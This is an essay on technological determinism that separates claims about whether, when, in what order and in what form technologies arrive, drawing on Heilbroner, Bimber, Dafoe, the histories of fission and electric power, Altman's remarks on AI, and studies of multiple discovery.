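# Is the technological future predetermined? Scientific discovery, path dependence and determinism in accounts of AI

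## What does it mean to say that a technological future is predetermined?

Technological determinism is a family of claims, including that technology develops by a logic of its own and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. Many writers hold both. Hard determinists think that technology alone settles the outcome, while soft determinists think that it strongly constrains the outcome but that law, prices and politics also matter. The main academic rival is the social construction of technology, a research programme that explains a technology's final form by the groups that used it, contested it and settled its meaning. Scholars have argued over determinism since the nineteenth century, first about mills and railways, later about nuclear power, and now about artificial intelligence (AI).

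Much of the argument goes wrong early because "predetermined" and "inevitable" are each used to make several different claims, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

### Discovery, invention and application

Discovery means finding a regularity in nature. An invention is a working device, and application is its spread and use.

Electric light went through all of these. In 1802 the chemist Humphry Davy ran a battery's current through a thin strip of platinum and saw it glow. Enough current heats a conductor until it gives off light. From the 1840s inventors built lamps on that principle, but the glowing part burned out too soon or cost too much. The invention came around 1879, when Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States each got a carbon filament to last in a glass bulb with most of the air pumped out. Application on a commercial scale came with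 generating stations such as the one Edison opened at Pearl Street in Manhattan in 1882, and the wires took decades more to reach most farms.

The gaps can be much longer. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) gave the example of Hero of Alexandria, who built a small steam engine in antiquity, many centuries before anyone ran a mill on steam. Heilbroner distinguished between discovering a machine and applying it as a technology. In the vocabulary above, Hero's engine was an invention. Anyone who says that steam power was inevitable has to say whether they mean its discovery or its application.

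### Five claims inside one word

A person who calls a technology inevitable may be making any of these claims:

1. Existence: someone will build it at some time.
2. Timing: it will come at about a given time.
3. Order: inventions come in a given sequence, so that this one must follow some and precede others.
4. Form: it will take one particular design.
5. Effects: it will change society in a particular way.

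Claims about existence, timing, order, form and effects are logically separate, except that a claim about when a technology will exist includes the claim that it will exist. Claims about order, form and effects are conditional, since they concern what happens if people build the technology.

An engineer in 1870 who knew of Davy's experiment and of the money that cities spent on gas lighting could reasonably have bet that someone would make a practical electric lamp. Betting on the decade would have been riskier. A hot carbon filament burns up in air, so a lasting lamp needed a near vacuum, and a good enough vacuum became practical only with the mercury pump of 1865. If the pump had come twenty years later, the lamp would probably have been late too. Because the lamp depended on the pump, we can also make a claim about order, that the good pump comes before the lasting bulb. But this dependence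 gives no reason to think that every society with a pump must go on to make bulbs.

The form of electric lighting looks much more open. American lamps screw into their sockets and run at about 120 volts, while British lamps traditionally have a bayonet cap and run at about 230, and both designs are physically possible. As for effects, electric light made it easier to run factories through the night, as gaslight had already begun to do, but governments could still restrict night work. In 1906, a group of European states agreed at Bern to prohibit night work by women in industry. One can therefore consistently believe that electric light was bound to come and had to follow the vacuum pump, that nobody could have predicted the year, and that people could choose the socket design and whether to allow night shifts.

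Some uses of the word are looser still. *Technology and the Production of Difference* suggests that people who call television or the Internet inevitable seem to mean that the product is so appealing that consumers will buy it if they get the chance. This is a claim about application that takes the product as given, leaving out the inventors, entrepreneurs and marketers who decided what to offer consumers.

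These claims are easily confused in discussions of AI. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders said in a video lecture that AI and robotics were going to transform the country, and that the strong disagreements were over what the effects would be and who would gain. He then proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and health insurance that does not depend on having a job. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes his starting point as wholly deterministic. That description fits his view that AI is coming better than his view of its effects, which he thinks legislation can change. The essay also contrasts public figures, nearly all of whom present AI as fundamentally out of control, with academic specialists, who favour some version of social shaping. That gap predates current AI systems.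 In 1998, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* was already criticising commentators on the coming century for writing of inescapable forces and historical laws.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern debate goes back to Karl Marx's remark in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. In *Young Karl Marx in the Age of Progress*, Siermiński (2025) finds two premises underlying Marx's writing of the 1840s. The Development Thesis is that history is the continuous development of the productive forces, roughly the tools, machines and skills people use to make things. The Primacy Thesis is that the level of those forces determines social relations. A reader can accept either thesis without the other, since the first is about how technology develops and the second is about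 its effects on society.

Scholars dispute whether Marx was a determinist throughout his career. Shaw's article *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* has the subtitle *Marx's Technological Determinism* and opens with Marx's statement that technology reveals how people form their social relations. But in much of the first volume of *Capital*, the influence runs the other way. In Marx's account of large-scale mechanised production, social relations shaped the machinery.

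Reference works usually credit the term "technological determinism" to Thorstein Veblen, an American economist of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who thought that machinery changed the way people reason. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn added the concept of cultural lag, in which society has to adjust to major inventions but often does so only after a delay. In Ogburn's account, institutions have some control over when they adapt but rather little over whether they do.

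Heilbroner revived the subject for historians of technology by asking whether technology follows a fixed sequence and how it shapes the social order. He answered yes to the first question, citing evidence such as simultaneous invention, but admitted that this evidence fell well short of proof. His claim covered technologies of production in societies that want to develop them, and he denied that it would let anyone predict when future discoveries would occur. He also thought that rewards and public policy influence where technology advances. His example was interchangeable parts, which failed to take root in France and England but succeeded in America, mainly because America had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions.

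His answer to the second question was more guarded. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive at one place at set hours, and people to supervise them. Heilbroner thought the machine imposes a pattern to that extent, but does not determine who owns the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, yet its technical base was much like that of older capitalism. Marx would have been closer to the truth, he wrote, had he said that the steam-mill gives society the industrial manager. Heilbroner likewise expected the computer to bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but would not say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar.

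Heilbroner closed by arguing that technological determinism is a problem of one historical epoch, in which market competition and science have released technical change while the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. On this view, the apparent autonomy of technology is a product of social arrangements and could fade if they changed. Later summaries of his position tend to leave out this restriction to one epoch.

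A generation later, Smith (1994) and the historian Leo Marx reopened the question in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays. It includes a reprint of Heilbroner's article and a new chapter in which he moved further towards soft determinism. According to the book's description, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control.

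### How strict a determinism?

In his chapter in that collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber asked which theories count as technological determinism. A review on the blog The Frailest Thing, also titled *Does Technology Drive History?*, describes the three accounts he identified. On the normative account, technology escapes political and moral judgement because a society has come to treat efficiency and output as its only standards. The unintended-consequences account is based on the fact that technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or can control. The nomological account (from the Greek for "law") is the strictest, and holds that the laws of nature and the state of technology so far leave only one possible course for social change.

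Bimber allowed only the nomological account to count as technological determinism, presumably for the following reasons. If a society's devotion to efficiency determines its future, the cause is an attitude, which people can change. Wars and elections have unforeseen effects as much as machines do, and an effect that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable. In *Determining technology*, Swer (2014) reduces Bimber's definition to the claims that laws rather than human will determine history and that technology plays a necessary part in determining it. Bimber took Marx as his test case and concluded that a theory of history that met his definition would be implausible.

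Swer objects that hardly anyone has ever held the view Bimber defines, which leaves "an analytic tool that no one can use". Most writers whom critics call determinists use "determine" as historians do, to mean shape, limit or decide. Even Heilbroner, whom the review presents as a representative of the nomological account, fits it poorly, because he hedged on social effects and confined the problem to one epoch. Swer better describes what people in this debate believe, but Bimber's strict definition is still useful because it guards against inferring "there was no alternative" from "technology matters a great deal".

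The idea that technology follows its own logic also combines two claims, which a discussion of the debate published by InformIT separates. One is that only internal standards of efficiency govern technical change, and the other is that technical change follows a fixed and necessary sequence. The first can be true without the second, because efficiency does not determine which of two equally efficient designs is developed next.

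Technological determinism differs from metaphysical determinism, the thesis that every event has a cause or, more strictly, that the state of the world at one moment together with the laws of nature permits only one future. Technological determinism requires that the outcome stay the same when human choices differ, whether or not those choices had causes. If metaphysical determinism is true, earlier causes fixed Edison's choice of voltage, but they equally fixed the agreement at Bern, and they worked through people's reasons and bargains, so technology has no special role. If it is false and chance affects who invents what, technological determinism could still be right, provided that someone else would soon have made much the same lamp. A person who believes in universal causation can therefore still sensibly ask whether a ban would work.

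The term "soft determinism" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. The philosopher William James coined it in a dispute about free will to describe a view he disliked, that people are free even though everything has a cause. Heilbroner borrowed the term from James, but in writing on technology it means only that technology is one strong cause among others.

### Contingency, path dependence and scale

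An outcome is contingent, rather than inevitable, if a different but possible earlier event or choice would have changed it. Almost every outcome is contingent by this definition, since a large enough catastrophe in 1800 would have prevented electric light. It is therefore more useful to ask how large a change would have been needed. An outcome is highly contingent if a different preference on the part of one engineer would have changed it. If only the collapse of industrial society would have done so, "inevitable" is a fair word for most purposes.

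A process is path dependent if where it ends depends on the order of events along the way, including small early ones. Mains voltage is a plausible example. Once households own 120-volt appliances, the supplier has a reason to stay at 120, and the early choice becomes costly to reverse. This general mechanism is called lock-in. An outcome can also be contingent without any such process, as when a parliament bans a device by a single vote.

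In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rehabilitate the concept of technological determinism. He argued that critics were mostly the ones using the phrase, as a way to dismiss claims without examining them. His typology treats technological determinism as a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's autonomy, on its power to shape society, or on both. A writer can hold one of these views without the other. Someone may believe that nobody steers the course of invention, but that societies absorb new inventions in very different ways. It is also possible to believe that a government was free to choose whether to build a motorway, and that the motorway then shaped life around it for a century.

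Dafoe also argued that determinist and constructivist findings can each be valid under certain conditions, most prominently at different scales of analysis. A historian who reads a lighting company's correspondence from the 1880s will find rival designs and decisions that could have gone the other way, while one who compares industrial countries in 1880 and 1980 will find that all of them adopted electric light, and both will be correct. *Dilemmas of Determinism* likewise traces part of the disagreement among scholars to the scale at which they work. Swer similarly notes that writers who think of technology as a neutral instrument tend to study single artefacts, such as hammers, which plainly do what their users want, while those with determinist leanings tend to study large systems, such as power grids, where it is far harder to say who controls them.

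The claim that outcomes converge at the large scale needs a mechanism, and Dafoe proposes military and economic competition. Convergence alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries copy one another. Fifty countries with electric light are not fifty independent trials, and a historian taking a long view can mistake one widely imitated early accident for a necessity. A historian who studies events closely can make the opposite mistake, overrating a choice because people fought hard over it when it would have made little difference fifty years later.

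## Are scientific discoveries not chosen, while their applications are?

Collections of quotations credit J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, with the remark that people find the deep things in science not because they are useful but "because it was possible to find them". A common view of technology starts from that idea. The laws of nature determine what there is to discover. Nobody chose that a uranium nucleus can split, for example, and no government can change it. But a discovery can serve many purposes, and people decide which to pursue. On this view, even if the discoveries of the next century are already settled, people can still choose which machines to build.

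The view is strongest when its holders concede that scientists choose what to work on and claim only that scientists don't choose what they find. They can also point out that discoverers often have no use in mind. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron in 1932, told the New York Times that year that he was afraid neutrons would be of no use to anyone, according to the physicist B. Cameron Reed's collection of quotations. Thirteen years later a bomb powered by a neutron chain reaction destroyed Hiroshima, and reactors using the same principle have since produced electricity, medical isotopes and plutonium for warheads. Oppenheimer also thought the choice lay in how discoveries are used. In a talk that Phillips Exeter Academy describes, he warned that science had given people the power to do many things "that we should not", a warning that makes sense only if people can choose not to do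 them.

### From "science" to "technology"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the reporter Cade Metz over dinner in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." Metz printed the remark four years later in a New York Times profile, which the NZ Herald (2023) republished, and described it as a paraphrase of Oppenheimer.

Oppenheimer's own sentence is harder to interpret because its original context is missing. The website Today in Science History traces it only to an epigraph in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, published in 1986, nineteen years after Oppenheimer's death. It is not in his two speeches of November 1945 on the bomb or in his 1947 lecture on physics. It could be a remark about scientists, who look for things out of curiosity, or about facts, which people can find only once they have the means.

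Replacing "science" with "technology" changes the claim considerably. Oppenheimer contrasted possibility with usefulness, but people build machines to use them, and a possible machine that nobody wants is usually not built. Machines also do not exist until somebody pays for them, unlike facts about nuclei, which hold whether or not anyone looks for them. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 until Concorde retired in 2003, then had no supersonic airliners for more than twenty years, although they were still possible.

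At the same dinner Altman showed Metz a contract under which Microsoft would invest US$1 billion in OpenAI, and he compared the company to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. If technology happened merely because it was possible, OpenAI would not need the money, so Altman presumably meant something else. Metz reports that Altman believes AI will arrive one way or another, which suggests a claim about investors and rivals, that someone else would find the money if he did not. The newsletter Obsolete objects to Altman's remark on the grounds that technology is the product of deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. This objection answers the literal remark well but is weaker against the charitable reading, on which people do choose, but enough of them will choose the same way.

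Another of Oppenheimer's remarks is closer to Altman's. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019), a blog post that collects statements by the bomb's makers, reports that he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after your technical success. He added that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb. The remark is about technology, but it describes a habit of engineers and physicists that people can resist.

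In his farewell speech of 2 November 1945, which Los Alamos National Laboratory republished in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*, Oppenheimer called building the bomb "an organic necessity", the phrase most often taken for determinism. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in its introduction to excerpts titled *Oppenheimer’s Farewell Speech*, reads him as justifying the pursuit of the bomb as inevitable. But the reason he gave was that scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give people more power over it. He also listed his colleagues' motives, including fear that the enemy would build the bomb first, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the hope that the United States would handle the weapon better than anyone else. These reasons explain why physicists were willing to go to Los Alamos, but not why a government paid for a laboratory there.

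### Nuclear fission and the decision to build the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. In January Frisch detected the energetic fragments in Copenhagen, and Frédéric Joliot did so independently in Paris. After Niels Bohr brought the news to America, teams at Columbia, Johns Hopkins, Berkeley and the Carnegie Institution in Washington confirmed it within days. They were fast because their laboratories already had neutron sources and detectors, and none of them could have chosen a different result.

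The date of the discovery was less fixed. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split nuclei without noticing. The same year, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that a heavy nucleus might break into several large fragments, but hardly anyone followed up because physicists expected neutrons only to chip small pieces off a nucleus. Uranium behaved the same way in 1934 as in 1938, so if someone had looked for barium among the products, governments would have learned of fission in peacetime, with five years to think about it before the war.

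The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Such a reaction needs each fission to release more than one neutron on average. In February and March 1939, while groups in New York and Paris were measuring this number, Szilard asked them to withhold their results. Fermi, by then at Columbia, reluctantly agreed. Joliot's group refused and published in *Nature*, and that one refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan. Within weeks German scientists had written to their government about nuclear explosives.

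Secrecy worked better after 1940. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured higher absorption, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project came to depend on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this hurt the German project. Still, although withholding a result could not change the fact, it affected who knew it and when.

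Knowing about fission also did not commit anyone to building a bomb. In Britain in 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small mass of uranium-235, the rarer and more easily split form of uranium, would explode. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that production looked more certain than before, and two days later Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". In an address printed as *Atomic Weapons* (1946), Oppenheimer put the cost at two billion dollars. Most of the money went into making the explosive material, and the speaker in a 2018 lecture published by the Atomic Photographers Guild complained that the legend of a few scientists on a mesa has obscured the many workers and vast factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge. German officials knew the same basic physics, but in 1942 they decided against an industrial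 effort because they did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war.

So far fission fits the view well. *Atomic Weapons* contains a version of it, with Oppenheimer telling his audience that the bomb was no new discovery about reality and in some ways "a very ordinary thing". But after the discovery, the laws of nature still limited how it could be applied. The physicist Emilio Segrè, whom Reed quotes, thought that all the committees and plans would have come to nothing if a few nuclear cross-sections, which measure how readily nuclei react with neutrons, had differed by a factor of two. In 1944 the Los Alamos physicists learned that plutonium from reactors undergoes too much spontaneous fission for the simple bomb they had planned. They had to find another way to assemble the plutonium or give up on using it.

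Building a bomb also became a much cheaper choice once the Americans had done it. Few governments could have paid for the first bomb, but Oppenheimer estimated that two billion dollars overstated the cost of further ones by something like a factor of a thousand, since others would only be repeating what the Americans had done.

Some scientists who worked on the atomic bomb thought there had been no choice. Chadwick said in 1969 that by the spring of 1941 he had realised a bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable". Joseph Hirschfelder, who worked at Los Alamos, wrote that after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery some country would sooner or later have made one. Both were looking back after the bomb had been built, when it was easy to see it as inevitable. Even if they were right that a bomb was bound to be made, it was still undecided who would make it, when, and what they would do with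 it.

### Electric power in Chicago, Berlin and London

A bomb is an extreme case because only a state at war would have paid for the first one. Electricity shows how much choice the same physics leaves in ordinary commerce. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared the electric supply of Chicago, Berlin and London from the 1880s to the 1920s. Engineers in all three cities knew the same laws of electromagnetism and could buy similar generators.

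In Chicago, Samuel Insull's private company absorbed its rivals and concentrated generation in a few very large stations. Berlin also had a dominant private company, but it worked under a contract with the city government, which shared in its income. Just before the First World War, London had 65 electric utilities, run by companies and borough councils, with about 70 generating stations operating at ten different frequencies. British engineers understood the savings from larger stations and repeatedly proposed consolidation, but Parliament and the boroughs, which valued local control, blocked it.

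Hughes's comparison supports the claim that people choose applications, but only over a limited period. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and standardised the frequency, so Britain moved towards the large interconnected systems that other countries already had. Politics delayed interconnection in London by about a generation and shaped who owned it, but did not prevent it, plausibly because power from big stations was cheap.

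### Would another successful science have found the same things?

If the laws of nature fix what people can find, any competent science should reach roughly the same results. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether, if a scientific result is correct, any other successful investigation of the same subject would have reached an equivalent one. Inevitabilists say yes, while contingentists say that a different science could have been as successful as ours without containing anything equivalent. Hacking gave himself a two on a scale where five meant complete agreement with the contingentists.

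His main example of a contingentist was Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist who wrote *Constructing Quarks* (1984), a history of particle physics. One of Pickering's cases concerns weak neutral currents, in which a neutrino strikes a particle and leaves again as a neutrino. In the 1960s experimenters saw events that might have been of this kind but attributed them to stray neutrons. By 1973 a promising theory predicted neutral currents. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, estimated the neutron background in a new way and announced that the currents were real. Pickering argued that both readings of the data were defensible, and that physicists adopted the new one because it gave theorists and experimenters fruitful work to do together. He thought physics might have progressed without quarks if physicists had made other judgements.

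Later events make this hard to accept for neutral currents. The same theory predicted the masses of two undiscovered particles, the W and the Z, and in 1983 CERN found both, with masses close to those predicted. If physicists had adopted the theory merely because it kept them busy, there would have been no reason to expect those predictions to be accurate. But their success does not prove that every rival theory would have failed.

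Inevitabilists commonly reply that contingentists should produce an alternative physics or stop claiming that one was possible. Léna Soler, Emiliano Trizio and Pickering collected the arguments in *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015). Soler argues there that the demand is unfair because a rival physics would need thousands of people working for decades in expensive laboratories, and society gives those resources only to the physics it already has. She has a point about the burden of proof, but her argument provides no positive evidence that a rival physics could have succeeded.

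Quantum mechanics comes closest to being a case where scientists could have settled on a different but equally successful theory. In the 1920s Louis de Broglie proposed that particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them. Most physicists preferred the interpretation associated with Bohr. In 1952 David Bohm developed de Broglie's idea into a theory that makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, and the philosopher James Cushing later argued that physicists could have settled on it first if events had gone differently. If Cushing is right, our picture of the atomic world is partly an accident. But a transistor would work under either theory, and the shared predictions matter more than the picture in determining what people can build.

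Oppenheimer seems to have held a position between the two camps. According to Dartmouth Library's *Listen to the Lecture*, which summarises one of his talks, he regarded scientific ideas as inventions rather than discoveries. He considered the idea of electric charge an invention, but thought charge itself was rooted in reality.

Different theories also lead people to different experiments. Bohm's theory prompted the physicist John Bell to ask whether any theory of definite positions must allow distant particles to affect one another instantly. The theorem he proved in 1964 led to experiments that physicists satisfied with Bohr's interpretation had seen little reason to try.

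### Choosing the question

Scientists choose whether to test for barium, even though they cannot choose how it behaves. In the lecture at Dartmouth, Oppenheimer said that people must choose which knowledge to pursue because nobody can know everything. For example, in 1939 he and his student Hartland Snyder showed that a heavy enough star could go on collapsing under its own gravity, and he then left the subject alone. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer’s folly* credits John Wheeler in the United States and Dennis Sciama in Britain with reviving the study of black holes after the war. The consequences of general relativity had not changed in the meantime, but physicists learned about them only when someone took an interest.

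People have long disputed how far outsiders can steer such choices. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists work like people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that can be fitted. He thought a central authority could halt or damage this work but could not direct it, because nobody can foresee the next step or its uses. As evidence, he recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any.

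Philip Kitcher (2001) replied, in effect, that science, unlike a puzzle, has no single picture to complete. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* he compared theories to maps. A street map and a map of the underground can both be accurate whatever people's interests are, but which one is worth making depends on what people want to do. Kitcher concluded that research priorities should reflect what well-informed citizens would agree on after deliberating together.

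The sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues (2010) used the term "undone science" for research that civil society groups consider worthwhile but that funders and scientists have left aside. One of their cases concerns people living beside American oil refineries, who collected air in plastic-lined buckets when fumes were at their worst. Regulators' standards mostly dealt with average exposure over long periods, so residents could show what was in the air but had little research on how short, intense exposure would affect their health. Polanyi's account explains this gap poorly, because measuring the effect of such peaks required funding, not an unforeseeable breakthrough.

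In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin measured how much individuals affect a field's direction. Their sample was nearly 13,000 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups articles by subject to identify the small subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared the subfields of those who died with similar subfields of those who lived. The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of the science, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

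After a star died, former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Scientists who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists were new to the subfield and drew on different earlier work. The economists found little sign that stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep rivals out. It seems more likely that outsiders had been unwilling to challenge a star in the star's own subfield.

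The study shows that who happens to be alive affects which problems a field works on and what ideas people bring to them. It doesn't show that any biological fact would have come out differently, and it doesn't establish whether the newcomers' findings would have arrived ten years later anyway. Many probably would have, since several people often reach the same result independently, a pattern known as multiple discovery. Still, engineers can build only on what scientists have already found, so in practice people partly choose their discoveries by choosing what to look for and when.

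### When the application comes first

The view also assumes that discovery comes first and people then decide how to use it. Economists call this the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development and production. They often attribute it to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the July 1945 report by Bush, who had advised Roosevelt on the bomb. Bush described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends and as the pacemaker of technological progress, and he wanted the government to fund it. The historian David Edgerton has argued that Bush did not hold the model in the crude form its critics attack, and that hardly anyone else did either.

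Two American studies of the 1960s tried to test the idea by tracing inventions to their origins. In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense examined some 700 research advances behind 20 weapon systems. It classed 91 per cent of them as technology and 9 per cent as science, with only 0.3 per cent coming from undirected basic research. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then sponsored a study called TRACES, which traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back fifty years or more. It found that about 70 per cent of the key events were research with no practical mission. Each study's findings suited its sponsor, but Hindsight also looked back only about twenty years. Basic science may matter a great deal to technology, but its effects may take longer than that to appear.

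Steam power fits the linear model less well. Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of an English coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of how much work any heat engine can yield until 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850. Newcomen did rely on earlier science, because his engine used atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had demonstrated in the previous century. But the theory of heat engines came from studying engines that people had built to drain mines.

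Oppenheimer's aphorism is the motto for the opposite view, but in his lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) he said that science had often developed in response to technological and even economic needs, and that it owed as much to technology as technology owed to science. His example was the new generation of particle accelerators, costly machines that would let physicists see things they otherwise could not.

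If people build first and understand later, their choice of what to build influences what they discover. A society that had never wanted to pump water out of mines might have waited much longer for thermodynamics. But it would eventually have found the same thermodynamics, because Carnot's limit applies to every heat engine, whatever its purpose.

AI research raises a further difficulty, because many of its findings are about things people made, and someone may have to choose what to build before there is anything to observe. When OpenAI's researchers trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020, they found that it could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. They could not have observed this before someone decided to build a model of that kind and size. The same is true of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance varies regularly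 with its size, data and computing power. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called such fields "the sciences of the artificial" in his 1969 book of that name.

These findings may still differ in how much they depend on that choice. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof applies to all ordinary computers, including those that nobody has built. A fault in one company's chatbot, by contrast, may be specific to that chatbot. Much of AI research falls somewhere between. Image-recognition networks of quite different designs learn to detect edges in their early layers, and neurophysiologists had found cells that respond to edges in the visual cortex of cats decades earlier. This suggests that edge detection depends more on the structure of images than on any engineer's design. Researchers can't make a comparable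 check on much of what they have learned about large language models, because few people have trained models of a radically different design at similar expense.

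## Do inventions arrive in a fixed order?

People can hurry or delay a discovery by choosing what to look for, but they may have less control over the order of inventions. Nobody could have designed a nuclear reactor before the discovery of the neutron. Heilbroner believed that such dependencies create "one and only one grand avenue of advance" that every society must follow to develop its technology of production. He placed the steam-mill after the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant after steam, and nuclear power after electricity.

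### Heilbroner's argument

Heilbroner had three pieces of evidence. The best known is simultaneous invention, which would be an odd coincidence if inventors picked ideas at random from everything physically possible. He inferred that they work along a common frontier of knowledge. He also observed that technology makes few leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Lastly, technology has usually seemed predictable, and he thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what it would be able to do 25 or 50 years later.

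The absence of leaps suggests that technology changes gradually, but gradual change can still go in any direction. Scientists' willingness to make forecasts is no evidence that the forecasts are right. In the year of Heilbroner's article, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright checked the list in 2002, about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields had.

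Heilbroner also gave two more persuasive reasons to expect an order. The stock of knowledge limits what an age can build, and so does the skill of its industries. A steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machine, in Heilbroner's view, came too early. Other industries must also change their products to suit a new machine, which takes specialised firms and capital that a society accumulates slowly.

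Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies on whether inventions arrive in a fixed order. He warned that people who see one machine follow another can easily conclude, wrongly, that it had to. He claimed only that a roughly ordered progression was plausible enough to investigate.

### How often do people invent the same thing?

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which according to Heleo lists 148 cases of multiple discovery. Newton and Leibniz, for instance, developed calculus independently, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the patent office on 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton examined some 260 cases in 1961, and noted that since the early nineteenth century different people had independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery. In AI, several researchers separately devised backpropagation,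 a method of training neural networks.

Inventions said to have been made at the same time were often made years apart. Ogburn and Thomas named five claimants to the invention of the steamboat, among them the Marquis de Jouffroy, whose boat ran on the Saône in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who knew about earlier steamboats when he ran his own on the Hudson in 1807.

A bigger problem is that a list of cases gives no rate. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. If there were 300 inventions in the period, 148 multiples would be about half of them, but if there were a million, 148 would be a tiny fraction. The lists also miss cases, because people often drop a project when they hear that someone else is ahead. Merton argued that every discovery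 with a single known author is a multiple that was about to happen. He was surely right about some of them, but the general claim is almost impossible to refute, since even a discovery that only one person made counts in its favour.

The pattern within Merton's list is informative even without a total. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people each grabbing one of 1,000 apples at random. The share of apples grabbed by exactly *k* people is then close to e⁻¹/*k*!, a Poisson distribution with an average of one. The formula gives 184 apples grabbed by two people and 61 by three. Merton's list had 179 discoveries made independently by two people and 51 by three. Price chose the number of people and apples to get a good fit, so the match proves little by itself, but the psychologist Dean Simonton later found a Poisson pattern in a larger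 collection of cases.

In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, treats Simonton's result as evidence that discoverers are interchangeable and that their discoveries were bound to come. He leaves out the rest of the distribution. In Price's example, nobody reaches for 368 of the 1,000 apples. A process random enough to produce so many multiples would also leave many discoveries unmade when they were ready to be made, at least until people tried again.

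Clancy looks for studies that count multiples against a known total. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. In his results, published in 1974, 63 per cent said that someone had anticipated their work at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said that this had already happened on their current project. Assuming that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. This is compatible with the career figure, because a scientist who runs that risk on each of 40 projects has about a 64 per cent chance of being anticipated at least once. Being anticipated can therefore be a normal experience even though most projects have no rival.

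Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data because structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models in a shared database before publication, usually in confidence. The database therefore includes teams that came second. Hill and Stein found that for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017, more than one team made the discovery independently.

The rate looks far lower for patents. Until 2013 American law favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply, and the Patent Office ruled on cases where two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 of these rulings from 1998 to 2014, about 0.02 per cent of the successful applications from roughly the same years. Clancy also estimates that at most 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented over a later decade. He hesitates to rely much on that figure because it comes from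 rejected applications, and some applicants may have been trying to adapt an invention they already knew about.

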